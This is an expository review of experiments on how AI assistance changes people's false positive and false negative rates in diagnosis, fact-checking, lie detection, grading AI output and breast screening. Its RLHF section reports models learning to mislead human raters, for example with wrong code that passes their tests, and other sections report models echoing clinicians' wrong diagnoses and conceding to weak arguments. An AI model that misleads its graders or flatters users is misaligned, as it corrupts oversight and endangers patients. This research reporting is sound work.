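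Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. As Sánchez points out, this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Doctors with GPT-4 were 82 seconds faster per case on average, but that difference could also be due to chance.

GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who used it evidently missed most of what it could offer, but the trial didn't test why. The researchers had developed a prompt that gave the model the whole case, while the doctors asked whatever they liked. The doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed good answers. Sánchez notes that these explanations are hypotheses.

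The scores can't show whether GPT-4 increased false positives, meaning diagnoses listed that the patient didn't have. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses and correct evidence. They gave no points for an implausible diagnosis, but they didn't deduct any either. A doctor who listed a dangerous, implausible diagnosis therefore scored the same as one who left the space blank.

A second trial from the same research programme had a clearer result. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomised 92 physicians and asked them how to treat and manage patients in five cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. They may have spent the extra time reading the model's answers or thinking harder, and either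 could have raised their scores.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, returned to the diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to work with the doctor. It gave its own analysis, listed where this agreed with and differed from the doctor's, and criticised both. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the model's analysis first and 43 wrote their own answers first.

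| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional sources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI beat conventional sources. The three-point gap between the two ways could be due to chance, as could the AI's lead over the clinicians who used it. Clinicians who used the AI first scored about 9 points higher than those who used it second on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

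Members of Everett's second-opinion group answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, so their gains and losses can also be counted. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, out of four for each case, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The published changes add up to 102 points gained and 13 lost. As in Chanda's study, there were many more gains than losses. However, the "before" answers also served as the conventional-sources baseline, so part of the improvement may come from answering a second time.

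Everett and colleagues credit their gains over Goh's 2024 trial to the collaborative design, because the cases, the scoring and the clinicians' baseline scores were nearly the same. The comparison is suggestive, but the two trials recruited different people a year apart. About 39% of Everett's clinicians used generative AI every week, compared with 16% of Goh's. Everett's team also showed every group how to paste the full case into the system, which alone could have solved the problem of poor questions.

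Pooled results suggest a real but small average benefit. Feuerriegel's *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians, found that assistance raised accuracy by a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical physician from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of unassisted colleagues. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no overall time saving in the three studies that measured it, and people with AI did not always outperform AI alone. When clinicians used models to write documents, quality improved but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%.

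These averages call for some caution. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe the risk of bias in this literature as substantial, including the risk that studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Better decisions may also do little for patients. In a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with more than 9,600 patients, an AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes (University of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). One possible reason is that many primary care patients get better whichever of several reasonable decisions the clinician makes.

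### What reasons add

Language models can also explain their answers in fluent prose. In principle, this should help a doctor catch mistakes, because a false step in the reasoning may be easier to spot than a false conclusion. But it could also make a false conclusion more convincing. In an early study, *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three experienced doctors agreed with proposed diagnoses significantly more often after reading a model's explanations. Between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors, so the increased agreement does not by itself show that the doctors became more accurate.

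Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of explanation in a randomised experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases that included scans and write the diagnosis in their own words. One group worked alone. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

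| | Single answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first answer correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right advice followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong advice followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

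The table offers little support for that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer. The reasoning made them somewhat more likely to accept right advice, but the version of GPT-4 that produced it was also right more often to begin with. When the diagnosis was right, faulty reasoning did not put them off. They followed the advice in 94% of cases with a faulty explanation and 91% with a sound one. They may have recognised the diagnosis themselves, in which case the reasoning was not what helped them.

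Attempts to remove the effect of the better advice have had mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning still has an advantage in a regression that adjusts for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, that advantage disappeared. But this test also drops the cases in which explanations could have made the most difference.

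The ranked list seems to have done harm in a different way. Radiologists who saw it followed GPT-4's wrong first choice more than twice as often as those who saw a single answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people choose from it and stop looking further. That would be surprising, because hospital doctors routinely write such lists to keep their minds open. The comparison is imperfect because each version of GPT-4 failed on a different set of cases, and on only four to seven of 20. Some radiologists may also have reached the model's wrong answer on their own, which the study could not rule out because nobody recorded what they thought before seeing the advice.

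### When the assistant agrees with the user

Unlike a conventional risk score, a chatbot's answer can depend on what the doctor already believes. If she types in her own diagnosis and asks for an opinion, the model may repeat it, and she may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

Everett and colleagues found in their own trial that the doctor's answers influenced the model's diagnoses, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case before considering those answers. In a sample of cases where the model had seen the doctor's answers first, its "independent" list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had seen only the case, its list contained all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other group for the same case just 3% of the time. The team noticed the pattern after the trial and checked only 58 cases, but the gap is very large. Of the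 clinicians in the second-opinion group, 97% said that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list. The two groups received different advice as well as receiving it at different times, which complicates the comparison between first and second opinions.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed this up with newer models in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They ran 61 published hospital cases through 21 configurations of eight models, 20 times each. The model received the case alone, with an expert's notes, or with misleading notes. The expert's list of possible diagnoses included the right one, while the misleading notes left it out and proposed harmful next steps.

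On average, models listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's notes and 5.4 points less often with the misleading notes. If leaving the right diagnosis off the list counts as a false negative, the expert's notes reduced false negatives and the misleading notes increased them. Part of the improvement probably came from copying, since the expert had already written down the answer. The misleading notes lowered GPT-4o's rate by 29.8 points but barely lowered Gemini 3 Pro's.

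The misleading notes also increased false positives, if recommending a harmful next step counts as one. GPT-4o repeated, at least once in its 20 runs, 78% of the steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 26% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11%. A doctor who made one of these mistakes and consulted the model to check her plan could therefore see it recommend the same mistake.

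A model's agreement is less informative the more easily the model is persuaded. Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinician argue with the model after it had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o accepted every argument for the right diagnosis when its own was wrong, but it also accepted 97% of arguments for a plausible wrong diagnosis when its own was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning accepted about 27% of arguments for the right diagnosis and 6% of those for a wrong one.

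Suppose a doctor and a model disagree, one of them is right, and the odds are even. She argues her case and the model concedes. Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is right as

acceptance of right arguments / (acceptance of right arguments + acceptance of wrong arguments).

For GPT-4o this is 100 / (100 + 97), or 51%, so she learns almost nothing from its concession. For GPT-5 with reasoning it is roughly 80%, but that model also rejects nearly three quarters of the arguments that would have corrected it. Simply making a model less agreeable raises its threshold for changing its answer, so it accepts fewer wrong arguments but rejects more correct ones.

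Doctors who treat a model's echo of their own opinion as new evidence count that opinion twice, which is a form of correlation neglect. The echo is especially hard to allow for because it is worded as the model's own analysis, and because models differ so much in how far they echo the doctor that experience with one is a poor guide to another.

A small change in wording helped in some cases. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert ones. But GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous steps. All of these experiments were simulations, so they measure how the advice changes, not what doctors do with it.

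### Headlines and accusations

Outside medicine, two experiments used yes-or-no judgments, which make the direction of the errors easier to see. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people true and false political headlines, some with a verdict from ChatGPT. Here, a false positive means believing a false headline, and a false negative means doubting a true one.

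ChatGPT correctly labelled 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, which adds false negatives, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain, which adds false positives. They were also more willing to share the true headlines that it labelled correctly.

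The effect of "unsure" may have been rational, despite appearances. ChatGPT caught nearly all the false headlines and was unsure about most of the true ones, so an unsure verdict was evidence that a headline was true. It justified somewhat more belief in the headline, but would mislead people whenever ChatGPT was unsure about a false one. Participants probably hadn't worked this out, though, since nobody told them how ChatGPT's verdicts were distributed across true and false headlines.

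Some participants could choose whether to see the verdicts. Those who chose to see them were more willing to share both true and false headlines, and more likely to believe the false ones. These differences may reflect the kind of person who chooses to see verdicts as much as the effect of seeing them. The model was also an early one, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in Agarwal and colleagues' latest update, would presumably be unsure about far fewer true headlines.

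The clearest shift in errors comes from lie detection, where people normally make very few accusations. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an early language model, to classify short written statements as true or false. It was right about 67% of the time, while people did no better than chance. Other participants then decided whether to accuse the writers of lying. A false positive here is accusing an honest writer, and a false negative is letting a lie pass.

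In the 2022 version of the study, people without the detector made accusations of lying 25% of the time. A third of those who could consult it did so, and they made accusations 86% of the time when it flagged a lie. Its users had a false positive rate 18 percentage points higher than people without the detector, and a false negative rate 36 points lower.

Half of the statements in such a test are lies, so these changes raise accuracy by 9 points. But they raise accuracy only if more than a third of statements are lies. If one statement in ten were a lie, and people behaved the same way, the detector would lower their accuracy by about 13 points.

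Choosing to use the detector seems to matter. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people who asked for its predictions followed its accusations more readily than people who received the same predictions without asking, although they were not naturally more inclined to accuse. The accusation rates fit two explanations. People who ask for a prediction may already trust the machine. Or accusing someone may have social consequences, and the machine's verdict provides an excuse, much as a recommendation to jail protects the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

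## Experiments on people grading AI output with AI help

People also judge the output of AI models, and developers use those judgments to train the models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. As answers get longer and harder to check, raters increasingly work with an AI assistant.

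In this section, a yes means accepting an answer as correct, unless stated otherwise. A false positive is accepting a wrong answer, which rewards the model for its mistake. A false negative is rejecting a right one, which penalises good work and may lead someone to look for a fault that isn't there. Scattered mistakes of either kind mostly add noise, but consistent ones do more harm because training pushes the model towards whatever raters reliably accept.

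### Training on graders' mistakes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this danger with raters who had no AI help. They trained small models of that period on two tasks: answering a two-choice question about a long passage and arguing for the answer, and writing short programs. They ran the training for the reading task twice, once with rewards based on ratings of similar arguments and once with rewards based on general chatbot preferences. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests.

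| Before → after training | Reading, task-specific rewards | Reading, general rewards | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| All judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in answers accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The models became barely more accurate. The study doesn't report a false negative rate, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If the models' accuracy had not changed, the rise in acceptances would equal the extra false positives minus the extra false negatives, and the rise in errors would equal their sum. On that assumption, nearly all the extra errors for programs were false positives. For reading, false negatives rose by about 5% of all answers with task-specific rewards and fell by about 1% with general ones.

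Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540). But the training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, and some of the resulting wrong programs, which were also harder to read, passed every test the raters wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to reproduce the training, and their results cast doubt on how ordinary it was. The code for the reading task cut each story so short that about 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the rewards was not given the story, so it could reward arguments for being persuasive but not for being correct. When the researchers supplied the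 full text and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With Llama 3.1 but without the full text, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human ratings. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters can't read everything. The finding that raters accepted more wrong answers from these models still stands, but the claim that standard training produces such models is now weaker. The 2024 result seems to show what happens when the source of the reward can't tell right from wrong. That is a good reason to help graders, but the result is a poor estimate of how often they are fooled.

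### Thoroughness and false alarms

OpenAI tried to provide that help in the same year. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that comments on faults in code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Some worked alone, and others started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. The comparison below uses bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's answers.

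| | People alone | CriticGPT alone | People with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of serious bugs | Lowest | High | About as high as CriticGPT alone |
| Invented bugs and nitpicks | Fewest | Most | In between |

A missed bug leads to a false positive, and an invented one leads to a false negative if the grader believes it. The ratings are of the reviews, not of decisions to accept or reject code, so they don't give the graders' own error rates. People with CriticGPT missed fewer bugs than people working alone but made more unfounded complaints. They made fewer unfounded complaints than CriticGPT alone, mostly because they deleted some of its comments, and they weren't noticeably less thorough.

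A critique that alleges more faults is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. CriticGPT generated 28 possible critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest score, which was its predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it flagged. With a larger bonus, CriticGPT caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. In signal detection terms, changing the bonus moves the threshold for reporting a bug. The human-machine teams did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting, which suggests a gain in the ability to tell good code from bad.

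An invented example shows how to choose between settings. A grader judges 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right.

| | No critic | Short critiques | Long critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives (of 200 wrong answers) | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| False negatives (of 800 right answers) | 16 | 40 | 120 |
| All errors | 116 | 100 | 150 |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 11.3% | 7.3% | 4.2% |

Short critiques produce the fewest errors overall. Compared with them, long critiques lead to 30 fewer false positives (wrong answers accepted) but 80 more false negatives (right answers rejected), so they are better only if a false positive is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false negative. That may well be true in training, because a developer who trains only on accepted answers can generate another answer to replace a good one that was rejected, whereas accepting a wrong answer trains the model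 to repeat the mistake. This reasoning fails if the critic keeps objecting to the same kind of good answer, such as code that uses an unfamiliar but sound method, because the model will then learn to avoid it.

The best setting also depends on how often the graded model is wrong. If half the answers were wrong and the rates stayed the same, the totals would be 260, 175 and 150 errors, and long critiques would be best. A critic tuned on a weak model may therefore raise too many false alarms about a better model's answers.

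McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic over ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critique did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This suggests that the first raters missed many faults. However, the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and there was no independent record of which answers were faulty. Some second raters may have believed critiques that described nonexistent faults.

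### Verdict or evidence

A critique gives the grader a conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, describes the risk that a grader who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer will always defer to it. An assistant could instead present what it found and let the grader draw the conclusion.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People recruited online judged whether single sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, while unaided individuals judged 75.1% correctly. The main test used the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. It judged only 60.5% of these correctly, which left room for people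 to improve on its verdicts. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's output or none of it.

| Accuracy on the 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

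(The 45% is calculated from the other figures.) With the full output, people gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. With the evidence alone, they gained less, but they did no worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI got wrong. In some of those cases, the quotations were probably still useful because the AI had found the right material but reasoned badly from it. The physicians in Chanda's study, who followed wrong advice when the citations seemed to support it, had seen the assistant's answer first.

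The columns depend on whether the AI's verdict was right, not on whether the sentence was true, so they don't give false positive or false negative rates.

Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly beat no help overall, though its 3.5-point lead over the full output could be due to chance. Bare search results and a "debate", which showed one case for the sentence and one against, didn't mislead people but didn't help them either. Offering people double pay for high accuracy did not make them less likely to follow the AI's wrong verdicts.

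Evidence stopped helping as the raters gained practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool judged 74.1% of these sentences correctly without help, and showing raters the evidence made no significant difference. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

Jain and colleagues used the AI's judgement on sentences where its confidence was high and a majority vote of people on the rest. In their headline result, overall accuracy was 89.3% with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw the evidence, but the second group included people who had practised in earlier rounds. When both groups were practised, the gap shrank to 0.2 percentage points (90.3% and 90.5%). Dividing the work between the AI and people was still more accurate than using the AI alone. It also produced most of the gain in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

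### Stronger models and shared mistakes

Wrong answers from newer models still seem to sway people. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, conversations that might contain deception and plans for household robots. Some people saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and each with a reason. Others worked through subtasks that Gemini 3 Flash had mostly filled in already. Three people judged each item, and the researchers used the most common answer.

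| Accuracy, without help → with help | Three answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Items the model got right | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

(The first row is calculated from the published shares.) Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Offering alternatives did little to help. In the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

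On the robot plans, AI help reduced false negatives but increased false positives, if a yes means that a plan is safe to carry out. The false positive rate on detailed unsafe plans rose from 10.3% to 18.8% with Sonnet's help and 15.1% with Gemini's, while people refused fewer safe plans. Sonnet itself tends to accept unsafe plans. Among clearly specified tasks on which it disagreed with unaided people, they rightly refused 48 unsafe ones that it accepted, and it rightly refused only two that they accepted. This tendency varies by task. When AI agents reported on trades made after insider tips, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people had judged correctly. Someone who copied those judgments would make more false negatives, if a yes means "honest".

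These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Shi and colleagues gathered the groups in separate rounds and can't show that they assigned people at random, and only 11 people judged the robot plans without help. The table also sorts items by the answer each model gave when working alone, which wasn't always the advice people saw. On one set of factual questions, the assistant had no web search, and accuracy fell by 26 points with Sonnet's suggestions. Both kinds of help displayed answers, so the study can't show whether evidence alone would work better with these models, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing this.

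Fewer corrections from graders matter for training even when accuracy holds steady. Developers often collect several grades for each answer and take the majority, which removes some of the mistakes that graders make independently. If three graders each have a 30% chance of being wrong about an answer, their majority is wrong 21.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time when they all follow the same advice. In the second case the grades also agree, so the developer can't find the mistakes by looking for disagreement.

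Replacing the people with a second AI is unlikely to restore the lost independence. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's and Gemini's failures correlated more strongly with each other (0.60) than with those of unaided people (about 0.41). CriticGPT was even closer to the model it checked, since OpenAI had built both from the same starting point. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could introduce consistent new biases into training data. A direct test would be to train one model on assisted grades and another on unassisted ones, then compare their answers, but they judged that too expensive.

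## Trials and records from medical screening

Wrong answers were common in most of the grading experiments, but in breast screening only about six women in every thousand turn out to have cancer, so even a small drop in specificity means many unnecessary recalls. In this section, a yes means recalling a woman for more tests, unless stated otherwise. A false positive is a recall that finds no cancer. Doctors usually discover a false negative as an *interval cancer*, which is a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

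### Early prompts on mammograms

*Computer-aided detection* is software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammograms in 1998. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram first and then look again at the marked spots.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested 19 radiologists on mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had cancers that the original screening had missed. The early software marked something on the mammograms of 82% of the women without cancer. With its prompts, the radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers rather than 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer rather than 16.9%. These rates imply that the radiologists' ability to distinguish cancer (d′) barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.51, while their threshold for recall (c) fell from 0.71 to 0.45, so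 they recalled women more readily.

Joshua Fenton and colleagues found a similar shift in routine practice in *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (2007). They studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which installed the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician, so the false positive rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%. The facilities recalled 32% more women (Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*) and did 19.7% more biopsies, without finding more cancers (Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*). Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be due to chance. MDedge's *Computer-aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* attributes most of that rise to carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread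 into surrounding tissue.

Overall accuracy fell by about three percentage points, because nearly all the women were healthy. The two error rates again suggest a lower threshold with unchanged ability. But Fenton's team also compared the full range of radiologists' ratings. Without the software, a woman with cancer had a 0.919 chance of getting a more suspicious rating than a woman without cancer. With the software, the chance was 0.871, as Roy and colleagues note, so ability may have fallen too.

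A before-and-after comparison at seven facilities could reflect early problems with new software. In a later follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms, also summarised in NEJM Clinician, specificity at facilities that adopted the software fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%. The recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity didn't change. Radiologists may have learned to ignore most of the software's marks.

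In digital mammography, the shift towards false positives disappeared, along with any sign of a benefit. Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. Specificity was 91.6% with the software and 91.4% without it, and sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, according to *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*. Radiologists found more carcinoma in situ with the software, but not more invasive cancer. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was significantly lower with it.

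British researchers Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues had already suggested how the software's prompts could cause false negatives. When the software failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong place, readers missed cancers that they could recognise unaided, apparently because they took the absence of a mark as reassurance. In a later analysis of 50 readers, Povyakalo's team found opposite effects that an average over all readers and cancers would have hidden. Prompts raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points on relatively easy cancers, but lowered that of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points on difficult ones.

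The software did better as a replacement for a second reader. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a British randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, one reader with the software detected 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it detected 199. The recall rate was 3.9% with the software and 3.4% without it.

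### The Swedish trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, tested a much more selective system. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Transpara, a commercial AI system, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth expected to get each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, radiologists could also display the AI's marks on suspicious spots after first reading the mammogram without them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

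*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up. Lund University reports the number of interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
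| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The false positive rate did not rise significantly with AI. There were 83 more recalls with AI than without it, of which 76 found a cancer and seven did not, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The confidence interval for the change in the false positive rate runs from a 9% decrease to an 11% increase, which rules out an increase as large as the one Fenton's team found. However, the rate was higher with AI among women aged 60 and over.

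The trial's designers wanted the AI to influence radiologists' thresholds for recall. Radiologists could see the AI's score while reading, which was meant to make them less willing to recall when the score was low and more willing when it was high. Hernström and colleagues call this intended effect a "beneficial bias", and Meyer and Kuchar's formula recommends the same adjustment.

Radiologists used their own judgment as well as the scores. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had recalled every woman with a score of 10, the recall rate would have been at least 7.2% instead of 2.1%.

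Radiologists' reliance on the AI may have changed during the trial. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists grew to trust the AI as they saw findings it had flagged confirmed. The trial's 20 months of screening were too short to show whether this trust would continue to help or eventually make radiologists check less.

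### German screening in practice

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study, PRAIM, from 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The AI tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net", which issued an alert if a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious mammogram to be clear. The alert is closer to review than to advice, although the radiologist could reject it.

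Because radiologists chose when to use the AI, the two groups were not directly comparable. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read each mammogram. The false positives below are recalls minus cancers, calculated from the published figures.

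| Number (and rate per 1,000 women) | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted rates, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 | – |
| Cancers found | 1,679 (6.4) | 1,202 (6.0) | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Recalls | 11,603 (44.5) | 7,727 (38.4) | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| False positives | 9,924 (38.1) | 6,525 (32.4) | 30.7 and 32.6 |

After adjustment, radiologists using AI found 17.6% more cancers, with no sign of more false positives. The unadjusted false positive rate was higher with AI, apparently because the radiologists who used AI most would have recalled more women even without it. The adjusted comparison is more believable, and several alternative methods gave similar results, but the conclusion about false positives depends on the adjustment, unlike MASAI's.

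The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts about mammograms they had just judged clear, and they changed their minds on 1,077 of them. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 1.7 false positives for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some.

The normal tags may have led some radiologists to dismiss cancers, as Taib's readers seem to have done with cancers that the AI had missed. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal. The group without AI found 25 among 107,164, and at that rate the AI group would have found about 36. But the numbers are small enough that the gap could plausibly be due to chance, and radiologists' choices about when to use AI could also have produced it. Even if the tags did cause radiologists to miss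 all 16 of those cancers, the safety net found many more.

Among women with normal tags, radiologists recalled 12.3 per 1,000 in the AI group and 10.8 per 1,000 in the other group. These unadjusted counts don't support the suggestion by Eisemann and colleagues that the tags might also prevent false positives by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women.

Two radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, so the AI didn't reduce the number of readings. They spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, but normal mammograms are probably quicker to read even without a tag. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI.

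### Why false positives did not rise

Newer systems raise far fewer false alarms. The software in the 2003 experiment marked the mammograms of most healthy women, whereas PRAIM's safety net issued alerts on 1.5% of mammograms. Radiologists can reasonably take a second look at alerts that rare without losing patience. Showing the marks after the radiologist's own reading is probably not the decisive change, since the early software was supposed to do that too.

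The effect on recalls also depends on whether AI replaces a reader or adds to the existing ones. The facilities in Fenton's study added prompts to an existing reading. MASAI added AI but removed the second reader from about nine mammograms in ten, which also removed one source of unnecessary recalls. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, cited by Eisemann and colleagues, replacing one of two readers with AI increased cancers found by 4% and reduced recalls by 4%. In a Spanish study that kept both readers and gave them AI support, recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%, and the number of cancers found rose substantially. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes AI used as an additional reader that could send more cases for a further human check, so it could add recalls but not prevent any. Its use increased cancers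 found by 0.7 to 1.6 per 1,000 women.

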